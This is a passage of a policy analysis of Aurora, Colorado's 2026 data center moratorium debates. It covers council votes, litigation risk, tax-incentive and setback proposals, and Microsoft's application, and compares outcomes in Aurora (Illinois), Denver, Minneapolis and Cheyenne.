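The simplest lineup that fits the total is the August one with Coffman switching sides. Alison Coombs, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina and Wiles would have joined him in supporting the re-vote, and Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson would have opposed it. This is only a reconstruction, because two members could have swapped sides since August without changing the total.

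The threshold of seven most likely comes from a two-thirds rule, since two-thirds of ten members rounds up to seven. Counting the mayor as an eleventh member would raise the threshold to eight, so the rule would have to exclude the mayor. Public bodies commonly require a two-thirds vote to set aside their own procedures, for instance to add an agenda item or bring back something they recently rejected. A special requirement for emergency measures is a weaker explanation, because Aurora's council had passed an emergency resolution on police communications with only six votes.

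If this is right, the council voted on whether to reopen the question, not on the moratorium itself. Harford described lawmakers as rejecting a moratorium, and in practice they did, since refusing to reopen the question ended the matter for the night. But this reading would also mean that a majority wanted to reconsider the pause and could have passed it under the ordinary six-vote rule.

A rule like this stops the losing side from bringing the same proposal back at every meeting until an opponent is absent. Developers and city staff also need to know that a decision will last more than two weeks.

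The rule works less well when the facts change, and they had changed a lot since August. Neighbors who said Trident had "blindsided" them could hardly have argued about it at the first vote. The council had also missed its own schedule for writing the rules. A council can address this by treating a substantially different proposal as new and requiring the usual number of votes.

### Could the city afford a lawsuit?

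The legal risk depended on what the council wanted to stop. A pause on new applications carried little risk if the city adopted it properly and gave it an end date, but the pause Coffman had sought a week earlier had none. If the motion would have revived Wiles's emergency resolution, a developer could also have challenged its form, as in the Colorado Springs bookstore case.

Those are good objections to that particular moratorium. Both are fixable, so they are not good objections to pausing at all.

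Trident was a different matter. Because its application was already in, a council that halted the review would probably have lost in court.

Losing in court might have cost the city less than the phrase "litigation risk" suggests, though. The state's vested rights statute compensates a developer for money it spends after the city approves its plan, and Trident's site plan was still in review. Vantage's most obvious remedy would have been a court order requiring the city to resume that review. It could also have sought money under federal law, but it would have needed to show more than a disappointing permit decision.

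The months a developer spends getting that order could matter more than the order itself. Baxtel listed Trident's first building for 2028, and a tenant who needs space that year may not wait for an appeal. So the city could have lost the case and still driven the project away. Some neighbors would have gladly accepted that outcome, but it is a bad way to run a planning department, because every other applicant would learn that following the city's rules offers little protection when enough people are angry.

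Coffman's statement would also have been useful to Vantage's lawyers. Courts consider a government's reasons when they decide whether a temporary halt requires compensation. Needing time to write better rules is a much stronger reason than wanting to stop a particular company, and the mayor had put the second reason on the public record.

### Rules that existed and rules that did not

Aurora's zoning and water rules already restricted data centers, and in September the council had added the ban on evaporative cooling. If the important protections are already in place, a pause mostly adds delay.

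The people near Trident wanted distance and quiet, but the protections that mattered to them were not in place, and the council had yet to agree on setbacks. By 26 October, 77 days had passed since the council told Batchelor to return with standards within 35 days.

However, an indefinite pause could have made the delay worse. Once applications stop, the people who most want strict rules have what they want for the time being, so they have less reason to compromise. Developers would push the council to finish, but members who dislike data centers could leave the draft in committee. A fixed end date would have solved much of this problem, though a council can always extend it.

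### What a pause would cost

The argument about investment is also much stronger against an indefinite pause than a short one. These projects take years, so a developer can plan around a six-month pause, and a company that has found suitable land and a large enough power supply won't usually abandon them over one delay. But if nobody can say when applications will reopen, it makes sense for the company to look in another city.

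If a project paid as much property tax as the QTS campus, a six-month delay would postpone about $2.3 million. Only part of that would be Aurora's, because most property tax in Colorado goes to school districts, counties and other local bodies. The city would also wait longer for sales and use taxes on the equipment, which could be a larger sum, depending on how much it had agreed to rebate.

The objection is most serious if the developer leaves for good, because the city would then lose that revenue every year. Nobody can tell in advance which developers would leave.

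Pauses elsewhere in the area had made Aurora's choice more important. Denver had stopped taking data center applications for a year, and Jefferson County, on the other side of Denver, had approved a 10-month pause. Companies that wanted to build in the area had fewer places to go, which probably made Aurora more attractive. Council members who wanted the investment could see an unusual opportunity, while those worried about noise and power could expect a rush of applications before the new rules were ready.

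Four days before the vote, Vantage asked for time. That gave members one more reason to wait, since a citywide pause might have blocked the new site the company was looking for.

But Vantage had promised nothing, and the council had an option between an immediate pause and no pause. It could have scheduled a vote on the moratorium for its next meeting, on 9 November, and asked Vantage for a written commitment before then. That would have given the company a two-week deadline. When the motion failed, Vantage was left without one, although Coffman soon created a new deadline by trying again.

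### "You all failed us"

Residents in the room shouted "shame" at the council after the vote. "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," Gary Zimmerman said, and his neighbors cheered, Harford reported.

If six of the eleven had voted for a re-vote, "you all" was unfair to most of them. Understandably, nobody in the audience would have cared. The neighbors had protested for a month, won over the mayor and apparently gained a majority, and they had still lost. A rule that lets five people defeat six may be sensible, but it is hard to explain to someone who expects a data center beside their home.

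Zimmerman's claim that they "needed" the moratorium is more doubtful.

### Would it have stopped Trident?

The October version of the moratorium probably would not have stopped Trident. If it exempted accepted applications, as the other proposals did, city planners could have gone back to work on Trident the next morning.

Coffman's statement on 5 October leaves some room for doubt. Pausing future applications would have given Trident's developer little basis to sue, so his talk of litigation only makes sense if he wanted to stop the project directly. He may have had a separate measure in mind or hoped to remove the exemption. Removing it would have raised the legal problems above, and Vantage would have had a strong case.

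The August vote could have mattered more. If the city accepted Vantage's application after 10 August, Wiles's pause might have kept Trident out, and Coffman's tie-breaking vote let it in. Otherwise, the August pause would have made no difference either. Aurora already had five data centers in its development process that summer, and Trident may well have been one of them.

An October pause could still have affected what came after Trident. Building on Vantage's other 35 acres, about half a mile away, would normally have required a new application. The directory Baxtel now describes HighPoint Elevated, about a mile and a half from Trident, as ready for data centers, though its developer first designed it for logistics. Port Colorado, an industrial development farther out, has at least 1,250 acres of buildable land. If the neighbors feared that northeast Aurora would become a district of data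 centers, it was reasonable to want a moratorium.

Microsoft submitted plans for a data center at 56th Avenue and E-470 in October, but the city did not begin reviewing them until 23 November. A moratorium that took effect on 26 October could have stopped the application before the city accepted it, though Microsoft might have argued that its filing date protected the project.

It would have been difficult to make the moratorium take effect immediately. If the council had introduced an ordinance on 26 October and approved it at the next regular meeting, on 9 November, publication and the 30-day wait would have delayed the start until about the second week of December, long after Microsoft filed. An emergency resolution would have been faster but easier to challenge.

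### The value of a threat

A moratorium that exempted Trident could still have put pressure on Vantage. Developers of large projects need a city's cooperation long after they file an application, and the city is not obliged to give all of it.

Tax rebates are the clearest example. During the council's debate on 9 November, Coombs pointed out that members already had "the ability to vote on every sales and use tax incentive" (Harford 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances*). Aurora's sales and use tax is 3.75 percent, so the tax on $1 billion of taxable equipment would be $37.5 million, and a rebate of half would save the owner almost $19 million. If Vantage or its tenant had hoped for a deal like the one QTS received, a council majority opposed to the project could legally have cost them a lot of money by voting against it.

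A vote for the pause would have shown Vantage that it faced such a majority. A 6-5 vote to reconsider the pause would have shown almost the same thing, because six of the eleven people who could vote on the company's future requests would have been willing to reopen the issue. Only a procedural threshold would have prevented a moratorium that night, and a new proposal might need just six votes.

The timing somewhat supports the idea that pressure mattered. Vantage was looking for another site by 22 October, four days before the vote. By then the September protest had taken place, and Coffman had reversed his position and called for a special meeting. Any of these events could have prompted the search, and the protest could have done so even if every council member had stayed silent.

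There is less evidence that the vote itself influenced the company. Eleven days afterward, Vantage was still saying that it had not decided to relocate, according to Harford. A company negotiating for new land might say that even if it had privately decided to leave, to protect its bargaining position. But the statement might also have been true, since the moratorium had been defeated and the application was still in review, so Vantage could keep both options open.

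## The pause adopted in November, and the Microsoft application

Two weeks after the October defeat, Mayor Mike Coffman tried again to pass a moratorium. On 9 November the council turned it down but advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers, Harford reported. The ban was still pending at the end of the month, according to Voltgrid News. An ordinance needs votes at two meetings, so the ban had probably passed only the first vote.

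### What the tax-incentive ban would change

Data center owners pay Aurora sales and use tax on servers and other equipment. The city sometimes agrees to return part of that money to attract a project, as it did with QTS. Under the ban, the council could no longer approve such deals for data centers. The QTS agreement would normally remain in effect because the city has already made it.

Council member Alison Coombs objected that members already vote on each of these incentives. The ban would give the council no new power, since a majority can already reject a rebate it dislikes. If a majority wanted one, it could repeal the ban with the same six votes that any ordinance needs.

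It would still make rebates harder to get. Repealing an ordinance takes two public meetings, and neighbors would probably notice, while a rebate for one company can pass as a single item on a long agenda. Developers would also stop counting on a rebate when they plan a project.

The ban would save the city money only if the data centers would come without rebates. Otherwise, the city would lose the share of the tax it would have kept.

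For QTS's campus, the price of electricity matters far more than the rebate. At full load the campus would use about 1,550 gigawatt-hours a year, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour would change its annual bill by $15.5 million. In about 15 months, that difference would exceed the $19 million limit on QTS's total rebate. A company choosing between Colorado and a state with cheaper power is unlikely to decide based on Aurora's sales tax.

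A company might choose another suburb served by Xcel over Aurora, since it would pay similar electricity rates in both. But Denver and Jefferson County had paused data centers, so Aurora had fewer rivals nearby than usual.

The ban would also take away some of the council's bargaining power. Where zoning already allows a data center, the city can't demand quieter fans or a wider buffer than its rules require, but it can offer a rebate in exchange for them. Coombs's approach would keep that option, but residents would have to trust the council to get something worthwhile in return, and after October many did not.

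### The pause that passed

On 23 November the council voted unanimously for a moratorium. It runs until 30 September 2027, or until the council adopts land-use rules for data centers, according to Voltgrid News, which drew on Sentinel Colorado's report. News that Vantage was giving up the Trident site came the same day.

The moratorium bars new data centers "west and south of the intersection of Powhaton Road and Interstate 70". Powhaton Road runs north and south, a few miles east of the E-470 toll highway, and Interstate 70 runs east and west. The description could mean only the land that is both west of the road and south of the interstate. It could also mean all land that is either west of the road or south of the interstate, which would leave only the city's northeast corner open.

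The second reading is much more likely. The Trident site and the neighborhoods around it are north of the interstate, so under the first reading the city would have paused data centers in southern Aurora but allowed them where residents had spent two months protesting. The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) also described the pause as covering most of the city.

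Developers can therefore still apply to build north of the interstate and east of Powhaton Road. Port Colorado, the industrial development farther out, appears to be in that area. This addresses the objection that the October proposal would send investment to other cities.

Coffman's October moratorium would have been indefinite, while the November one lasts at most 311 days unless the council extends it. It also ends early if the council adopts rules, a sensible addition because members who want data centers can now end the pause by agreeing on standards.

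However, the council may argue about which rules are enough to end the pause. A setback is a land-use rule, so a developer could claim that adopting one is enough, even if the council is still working on noise rules. Unless the ordinance lists the required rules, the council would do well to settle this before adopting any.

Like the earlier proposals, the November moratorium exempts applications that have already been accepted, and Sentinel Colorado named Trident as one of them.

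### Who changed their votes

Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson voted in August against Amy Wiles's proposed pause. The November vote was unanimous, so any of the five who voted then had changed position. Coffman, who broke the August tie against Wiles, had already changed his in October.

The new terms are probably the main reason for the reversal. In August, opponents argued that a pause would drive business away. They could support the November version without giving up that argument, because it has an end date and leaves part of the city open.

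By then, members also no longer had to worry that a pause would keep Trident where it was, because Vantage was leaving the site. The best reason to vote no in August had been the promise of quick rules, but 105 days later the council still had no setback rule.

Elections may also have mattered. Bergan, Gardner, Hancock and Lawson hold seats that are up for election in November 2027, about a month after the pause ends. Voting against the pause would have been hard to explain to residents of northeast Aurora, and by then it offered little benefit. Andrews won his seat in 2025, so this explanation fits him less well.

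### Microsoft's application

The moratorium and Vantage's departure "took the stress off us," Dan Bergander said in The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). Members of Join Unite, the residents' group that fought Trident, had only a few days to celebrate before they learned that Microsoft had applied to build a data center near 56th Avenue and E-470, about a mile north of the Trident site.

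CBS Colorado found Microsoft's application in documents on the city's website and reported it on 29 November, according to Voltgrid News. Microsoft submitted it in October and revised it on Friday, 20 November. A city letter scheduled the review cycle to start on Monday, 23 November, and the council voted for the pause hours later.

Join Unite's members questioned the timing, which does look bad. Sentinel Colorado reported on 18 November that another moratorium was coming up for a vote, Microsoft revised its application two days later, and the city started its review on the next working day.

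The timing may also have an innocent explanation. A company needs months to prepare plans for a building this size, so Microsoft must have started long before the November proposal existed. It owned the land and in October had filed a subdivision plat, a map that divides land into lots. If the planning office routinely starts its reviews on Mondays, the dates would have been the same without any favoritism. Still, Microsoft could follow the council's debate, as the neighbors could, and a company that knows a pause may be coming has good reason to answer the city's comments quickly.

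The failed vote on 9 November may have mattered more than anything the planning office did. An emergency pause adopted that night would have come two weeks before the review began. It might have stopped the project if Microsoft's October filing was incomplete, but state law would probably have protected the project anyway if the filing was complete.

### Is Microsoft exempt?

By 29 November, the city had not said whether it considered Microsoft's application exempt, and Microsoft had not commented. E-470 is west of Powhaton Road, so under the likelier reading of the boundary, the site is inside the paused area and Microsoft needs the exemption.

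Microsoft very probably has a vested right. Colorado's vested rights statute goes by the day a developer submits a substantially complete application. Microsoft did so more than three weeks before the vote if its October version was complete, or three days before if the city needed the November revision to begin its review.

The moratorium's own test, whether the city has accepted the application, leaves slightly more room for argument. The city could argue that starting a review is not the same as accepting an application, but planners usually check that an application is complete before scheduling a review, and a letter giving the start date suggests that they had done so.

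The form of the moratorium could make Microsoft's position even stronger. If it was an ordinary ordinance, the 30-day wait kept it from applying to anyone on the night of the vote. An emergency measure could have taken effect sooner.

Events since the vote also suggest that the application is going ahead. Harford reported on 1 December that Microsoft was moving forward. Wiles, who had wanted a pause since August, did not call for the city to reject the project. She said members would like Microsoft to move "a little bit further away from homes" and hoped to "find a way to compromise", according to The Denver Focal. Her interest in a compromise suggests she did not think the moratorium covered the site.

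### A data center plan from 2022

The city had approved plans for a data center at almost the same place more than four years earlier. In March 2022, the planning commission voted 6-0 to change the master plan for a 716-acre property north of 56th Avenue, according to the City of Aurora's *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022). The change accommodated a data center on the east side of E-470, next to 56th Avenue.

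The commission mostly discussed the fence. City staff could normally have approved the change, but the applicant also wanted exceptions to the fencing rules, which required a public hearing. One commissioner asked whether the landscaping would be outside the fence. Another said the fence would look much better than chain link with barbed wire. The chairman said he was happy that a data center would be coming to Aurora.

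The location in the 2022 summary fits Microsoft's project, but the summary names no data center company, so it does not prove that the commission had that project in mind. City staff told the commission that both zoning districts there, Mixed Use-Airport and Airport District, permitted the proposed uses. If Microsoft is building on that land, the zoning already allows a data center, and the council would have no vote on whether one belongs there.

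It would also mean that Gary Zimmerman, one of the neighbors, was partly wrong about the zoning. He told The Denver Focal that Microsoft's site was across the street from land zoned for homes, which is consistent with the 2022 plan, and that "the entire area is zoned residential", which is not. His main complaint, that an industrial building would be close to houses, holds up either way.

Residents could have objected in 2022, and the council had until 28 March that year to take up the decision, but few people would have followed a hearing about fences on vacant land.

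### 385,000 or 1.5 million square feet?

Reports differ on the size of Microsoft's data center. CBS Colorado, working from the city's documents, put it at about 385,000 square feet, roughly a quarter of Trident's size. The Denver Focal gave the same figure on 29 November, but on 7 December it reported 1.5 million square feet, citing plans submitted to the city.

The larger number may be a mistake, because The Denver Gazette had reported exactly that size for Trident. A writer covering both projects could easily have mixed up the two figures.

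Both numbers could also be right. Four buildings of 385,000 square feet would total 1.54 million, so the smaller figure might be for the first building and the larger one for the whole campus. The size of the site makes this plausible. Cleanview, a commercial service that tracks data center projects, lists Microsoft's site at 260 acres. A single-story building of 385,000 square feet would cover less than 9 acres, or about 3 percent of the site, and few companies would buy so much land for one building of that size.

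The better figure for the application now in review is 385,000 square feet, because CBS Colorado's account of the documents is more detailed. Microsoft could well build more later. Bergander raised that possibility when he called for a "Reader's Digest version" of the site plan, asking, "Is this just the first building of five buildings?" The subdivision plat could show how Microsoft has divided the land, which would help answer his question.

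The moratorium's effect also depends on how much of the campus the application covers. If it covers only one building, Microsoft would normally have to file again for the others, and the pause would block those filings until it ends. New setback rules would apply to them too. If Microsoft has already filed a plan for the whole campus, it could argue that the first filing protects every building.

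No one has published the project's power demand. Scaling down the earlier estimate for Trident by floor area gives roughly 40 to 100 megawatts for the 385,000-square-foot building. With as many generators per megawatt as QTS, the building would have about 30 to 80 diesel generators. Four such buildings would affect the neighborhood about as much as Trident.

Tara Miller, another member of Join Unite, said the city-by-city "patchwork approach" was not working, but the industry has opposed state rules as well. Vantage registered five lobbyists against a 2026 data center bill, SB26-102, on the first day of the legislative session, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. Tract, a Denver company that acquires land for data centers, also opposed it and spent $169,500 on lobbying.

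### The setback dispute

The council banned evaporative cooling in September but remained divided over how far to set data centers back from homes, Sentinel Colorado reported. Wiles had wanted larger setbacks since the summer and doubted that the majority would pass them.

The cooling ban came first because Aurora's water utility already restricted evaporative cooling, so the ban changed little. By contrast, every extra hundred feet of setback removes buildable land that an owner may have hoped to sell to a data center company, and on a small site it can rule out the project.

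The council was due to consider a proposal on December 7 that would prohibit data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land. From 750 feet to half a mile, a data center would be a conditional use, so the council would decide case by case. Wiles called this "a good compromise".

A circle with a half-mile radius covers about 503 acres, more than 12 times the roughly 41 acres within a 750-foot radius, because area grows with the square of the distance.

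The buffers would cover far more land around a neighborhood than around a single point. Around a square mile of residential zoning, the 750-foot ban would cover about 400 acres outside the neighborhood, and the council would have the final say over data centers on almost 1,400 more. Some of that land would be unsuitable for data centers anyway, and buffers around different neighborhoods would overlap. But in a growing suburb, the half-mile rule could give the council a vote on data centers across much of the land near existing roads and power lines.

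That vote is probably the most important part of the proposal. The 750-foot ban alone might not have kept Trident out, since the site was probably large enough for Vantage to move the buildings farther from homes. The half-mile rule would have let the council reject the project, or require quieter equipment and a better layout as conditions of approval, after a hearing where neighbors could influence the decision.

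The city will also need to specify whether the distance is measured to the data center building or to the edge of the developer's property. If it is measured to the building, a developer with a large site can comply by placing the building farther from homes. Measuring to the property line could rule out the same site because one corner is too close to homes.

AI Now Institute's *Establish Setback Requirements* recommends at least half a mile between a data center and the nearest residential property line. Aurora's proposal would allow exceptions within that distance. Noise at half a mile would be roughly 5 decibels lower than at 750 feet if the equipment is in a long row, and roughly 11 decibels lower if it is close together. Most people hear a 10-decibel drop as about half as loud. The extra distance would help, but a well-designed building at 1,000 feet could be quieter than a badly designed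 one at 2,000.

The council also planned to consider limits on vibration and low-frequency noise. Walls and windows block a low hum less well than a high-pitched whine, and common noise meters are set to give low sounds less weight. A data center can therefore meet an ordinary noise limit and still keep people awake.

Zimmerman thought those limits were useful but not enough. "Distance is what protects us," he said. He uses AI and does not oppose data centers in principle, but he wants them built far from homes and hospitals.

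### Why the rule measures from zoned land

Wiles argued that measuring the buffer from existing houses would leave a gap. A company could build a data center beside an empty field zoned for homes, and a homebuilder could then put houses right next to it. The data center would have met the rule when the city approved it, but the people who moved in later would have no buffer.

This matters in northeast Aurora, where subdivisions are still going up. Zoning also gives developers a clearer rule, because a company can check the zoning map before it buys land. Under a rule based on houses, the permitted sites could change each time someone finishes building one. Wiles said her version would protect businesses as well as future homeowners.

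The disadvantage is that a field could block a data center for years even if nobody ever builds a house on it. That seems acceptable, since the field's owner can ask the city to rezone it if homes no longer make sense there.

A rule that counts only residential zones might not protect people who live in mixed-use districts. The council could protect them by including any district that allows housing.

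### Getting Microsoft to move

If Zimmerman is right that Microsoft's site is across the street from residential zoning, the setback would prohibit at least part of the project under a new application. It probably can't affect the current one, because Microsoft filed first. If so, the city can only try to persuade Microsoft to move, and Wiles said she hoped the city could find the company space farther from the Windler neighborhood.

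The November moratorium makes it difficult for Microsoft to move to a nearby site. A different site would normally require a new application, which the pause would block anywhere west of Powhaton Road. The company could move to the open northeast corner, wait for the pause to end, or ask the council for an exception. It could also keep its current site and its place in the review.

Microsoft would also have to pay for new land and new plans, and it might lose months of work. The city could offer a tax rebate to cover some of that cost, unless the council finishes passing its ban on incentives.

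## What happened in other cities that faced the same choice

Four other cities voted on a data center moratorium before Aurora, Colorado, adopted its own. Of the three that approved one, only Aurora, Illinois, has finished writing its rules.

| City | Vote on a pause | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Illinois | 10-1 for, September 2025 | 180 days | Detailed rules in March 2026 |
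| Denver | Unanimous, May 2026 | One year | An advisory group, no rules yet |
| Minneapolis | 7-5 for, June 2026 | Six months, counted from May | A veto, then no pause and no rules |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 8-1 against, May 2026 | One year proposed | Promises to ask more of developers |

### Aurora, Illinois, finishes its rules

The Illinois pause covered warehouses as well as data centers, because the city code treated data centers as a type of warehouse. Carl Franco cast the only vote against the pause, The Voice reported. It exempted routine maintenance at existing data centers and any project with a complete application. Other developers could ask for conditional processing of a new application or file a hardship appeal, according to the City of Aurora. An owner who is losing money can try an appeal before suing.

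Four senior officials, responsible for development, zoning, sustainability and legal affairs, led the work. They studied other cities' rules, held public meetings and drafted four ordinances. It was close. Staff invoked a one-time 30-day extension in case the council needed longer, according to The Voice's *Aurora approves new, first-of-its kind regulations on data center development*. The council passed the ordinances anyway, at a meeting of nearly five hours where most of the 17 speakers opposed data centers. (The Voice dates the vote to 24 March, the city to 25 March.)

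Under the noise rules, a developer must measure the existing sound at the site, model what the data center would add, and meet separate limits for day and night. The city checks the finished building before issuing the final occupancy permit, and the operator must test the noise every year after that. The check before occupancy is probably the strongest part, because models can be wrong and the developer can't earn rent without the permit.

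Operators may test only two backup generators at a time. If each pair ran for half an hour, a campus with 138 generators, like the one QTS plans in Colorado, would take about 35 hours to test them all. Neighbors would get less noise and exhaust at any one moment, but for more hours.

The city limits data centers' energy consumption, bans small nuclear reactors and requires developers to install either on-site renewable generation equal to 25 percent of peak load or batteries that can supply half the peak load for 15 minutes. It accepts alternatives if neither is feasible. A 100-megawatt data center would need 25 megawatts of solar panels, which would cover well over 100 acres, or a 12.5-megawatt-hour battery, which fits on a small lot. Most developers will almost certainly choose the battery. It can help during a brief outage or a short peak in demand, but it generates no electricity and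 stores only about half a percent of what the data center would use in a day, so this rule won't help much with household electricity bills.

The water rules limit total use and ban evaporative cooling, which Aurora, Colorado, also banned six months later. An outside engineer must model how much water a project would consume and how it would affect water quality.

Every new data center is now a conditional use that needs a public hearing and the council's approval. Existing data centers must also follow some of the rules, including the limit on generator tests, continuous vibration monitoring, and annual reports on energy, water and noise. Complaints from people living near the existing data centers had prompted the moratorium, but the moratorium alone could not help them.

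The city had five data centers operating and five more in development when the rules passed. The pause exempted complete applications, so some of the five in development may go ahead under the old standards.

### Denver is still choosing its rules

Denver's pause came out of a fight over one data center, which CoreSite was building in Elyria-Swansea, a neighborhood in northeast Denver. Residents had opposed it for about a year. The zoning code allowed it "without any community meetings, without the need for City Council to approve," council member Darrell Watson told Denver7. The city had approved it as a "wholesale trade or storage" facility, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026).

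Denver's moratorium applies to projects whose main use is a data center. CoreSite's first building, which was exempt, was nearly complete by August. The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* (2026) reports that council president Amanda Sandoval apologized to the neighbors at the May hearing for not stopping the project in 2024, when CoreSite asked for a $9 million tax incentive. Refusing the incentive would not have taken away CoreSite's right to build, but it might have changed the company's plans.

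More than six months after the vote, Denver has produced a working group and a timetable. The city named the group's 26 members on 7 October, according to *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (Booth and Lenz, 2026). That was nearly five months after the vote, most of the time Aurora, Illinois, needed to complete its entire process. Denver set aside $400,000 for the process and hired two outside firms to run it. The plan called for at least seven residents in the group, along with people from utilities, unions, industry, universities and health care.

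A group that broad may produce rules that more people accept, but it can only advise. Alfonso Espino, who organizes neighbors of the CoreSite building, told Denver7 that the process felt like "a dog and pony show" that would end in recommendations the city could ignore.

A more immediate problem is that developers could file applications after the moratorium ends and before the new rules begin. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) reported that the group's recommendations are due by May 2027, the moratorium ends on 21 May, and the council expects to take up a policy package that summer. The mayor's office and the council sponsors agree that the deadline should move if necessary, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*. But an extension would take the pause past one year, which could make it harder to defend in court.

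Watson also said the new rules would apply to the CoreSite building, which is realistic for some of them. A city can't easily apply a new setback to an existing building, but it can often require noise tests or annual reports from every operator, as Aurora, Illinois, did. CoreSite's two later buildings would have to meet all of the new rules.

### How the Minneapolis pause ran out

On 21 May the Minneapolis council voted 8-5 to introduce an interim ordinance for a moratorium and send it to a committee, according to City of Minneapolis' *Ward 11 Scorecard* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) described that vote as enacting the pause, but the council didn't adopt the ordinance until June, by a vote of 7-5. The six-month pause ended on 21 November, so it seems to have taken effect when the ordinance was introduced, without the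 wait that an ordinary ordinance involves in Aurora, Colorado.

The Minneapolis City Council exempted downtown data centers smaller than 350,000 square feet from its moratorium because downtown had empty offices and falling property values. Adam Duininck, who leads the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, said in MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* that the projects he supported would use about 10 to 20 megawatts. He argued that a data center on a floor or two could pay for the renovation of a vacant tower. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer later said that when downtown values collapse, the tax bill "moves onto homeowners and renters". Her argument would not apply to an empty field beside a highway in Aurora, Colorado.

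Minneapolis staff had rules ready before the deadline. Their August draft would have allowed data centers downtown and let developers apply to build along many commercial streets elsewhere, according to *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), a newsletter from a council office that opposed data centers anywhere in the city. By November, the staff proposal allowed data centers only downtown and capped server space at 175,000 square feet, MPR News reported in *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026). The planning commission wanted a cap of 50,000 square feet and a council vote on every project. The city had received about 1,600 written comments, and almost half called for a ban.

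On Monday, 9 November, attempts in committee to pass a ban or require council approval of each project failed 6-6, with council member Jamison Whiting absent. The committee then unanimously backed a compromise that capped server space at 150,000 square feet and allowed new data centers only in existing downtown buildings that also had other uses.

Whiting was back by Thursday. Supporters added case-by-case approval to the ordinance, and the package passed 7-6 with his vote, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026).

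Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance a week later. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis mayor vetoes council’s data center ordinance* (2026), he objected to the new amendment and to the limit on which buildings could hold data centers, and said the result would be "a de facto ban". He offered to sign the original staff proposal. An override needed nine of the 13 members, so the seven supporters had to win over two opponents. They failed on 20 November, and the moratorium expired the next day.

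Council member Jamal Osman had warned that Frey would veto case-by-case approval. Frey might also have vetoed Monday's compromise, since it also restricted data centers to existing buildings, but he had promised to sign the staff proposal. Seven members still supported the amendment, knowing that a veto could leave the city with no rules.

Frey argued that case-by-case votes would lead to "arbitrary rule making", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). Aurora, Illinois, requires a council vote on every data center, so the objection is weak if it is only about voting case by case. But councils normally have to judge a conditional use against written standards, such as noise and traffic. Aurin Chowdhury, who sponsored the pause, wanted members to consider what the computers would be used for, such as AI surveillance. A refusal on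 that basis would be much harder to defend as a land-use decision.

The deadline also helped Mayor Frey more than the council majority, because he could wait. When a pause expires without new rules, the old zoning applies again, and the people who wanted strict limits lose.

On the day the override failed, the Minneapolis council sent a new ordinance to the planning commission. The city's *Data centers* lists a commission hearing on 14 December and an expected council vote on 17 December. That leaves at least 26 days with neither a pause nor new rules. The harm may be small, since preparing a serious application takes months, but a developer with plans ready could apply during that time.

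The developer of the best-known project had already dropped its plan to buy a former newspaper printing plant beside apartment buildings in the North Loop, a downtown neighborhood, after a public backlash. The moratorium would have allowed the project if it was under 350,000 square feet. As with Trident, the neighbors' opposition seems to have mattered more than the moratorium.

### Cheyenne says no

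Cheyenne, about 100 miles north of Denver, had more than a dozen data centers and, by some estimates, proposals for 40 to 70 more. On 26 May, its council heard from more than 50 residents for about five hours, according to WyoFile, a Wyoming news site, though Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026) gives the time as about three and a half hours. The council then rejected a one-year data center moratorium by voice vote, with only the sponsor, Mark Moody, voting yes, according to KGAB's *Cheyenne City Council Votes Against Data Center Moratorium*. KGAB and WyoFile give the count as 8-1, while Meadows (2026), in *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium*, gives it as 9-1.

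Under Moody's mild proposal, city staff would have studied electricity rates, water and the environment, and reported by 1 April 2027. He wrote that most of the data centers in the city's business parks had been "net positives", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Cheyenne Residents Push For 12-Month Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026).

Opponents of the pause in Cheyenne said the city already knew enough about data centers' water use. Mayor Patrick Collins said data centers used 1.48 percent of the city's water and that existing plans would raise the share to 3 percent. Those figures are reassuring about the existing plans, but more data centers may follow. If another 40 to 70 each used as much water as the current ones do on average, the total would reach roughly 6 to 10 percent. It could be well below that with newer cooling or higher with larger buildings, so a study would have been useful.

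Council member Ken Esquibel argued that the city was the wrong place to stop data centers. The state sets tax exemptions, handles pollution and issues permits for large industrial projects, so he told residents to take their case to the capitol. But one resident, Michelle Cobb, had asked for "a big buffer zone" around populated areas and worried about rezoning, and cities ordinarily handle both.

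Union workers opposed the moratorium most strongly. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter, said local workers had lived away from their families until Meta's construction brought them home, and that a moratorium would send the companies elsewhere. Workers who depend on one project starting as another ends could have to leave town again if there were even a one-year gap.

Council members promised to negotiate harder with companies instead of imposing a pause. Larry Wolfe said the city needed to "demand more of these companies" and called their current donations "chump change" for them. The promise has no deadline, and a company that already has the zoning it needs can refuse the city's demands.

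The Cheyenne council had more power over land outside the city limits. A council generally has wide freedom to refuse an annexation, so it can ask for road money or a buffer before it agrees. In late April, a month before it rejected the moratorium, the council postponed until September a decision on annexing about 1,260 acres west of town for a data center, Tolman reported. The land is almost 12 times the size of the Trident site. Council members and the public had learned only a week earlier that a developer was already arranging to buy it.

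Heather Madrid, who was collecting signatures for a moratorium of 12 to 18 months, told KGAB after the vote that her petition would continue.

### Do moratoriums lead to better rules?

People who favor pauses mostly argue that they give cities time to prepare before deciding. Chowdhury called the Minneapolis moratorium a chance to "gather information, engage the public, and establish clear rules before major decisions are made". Moody said much the same in Cheyenne.

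*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that a pause matters less than the oversight that should come with it. A moratorium may quiet residents for a while, but it won't slow projects already underway or reduce the demand for computing. For it to work, the city has to use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more, and bring residents, industry and lawmakers together. Brookings also wants lasting protections, such as audits or reporting requirements for data centers and state rules that shield other customers from higher electricity bills.

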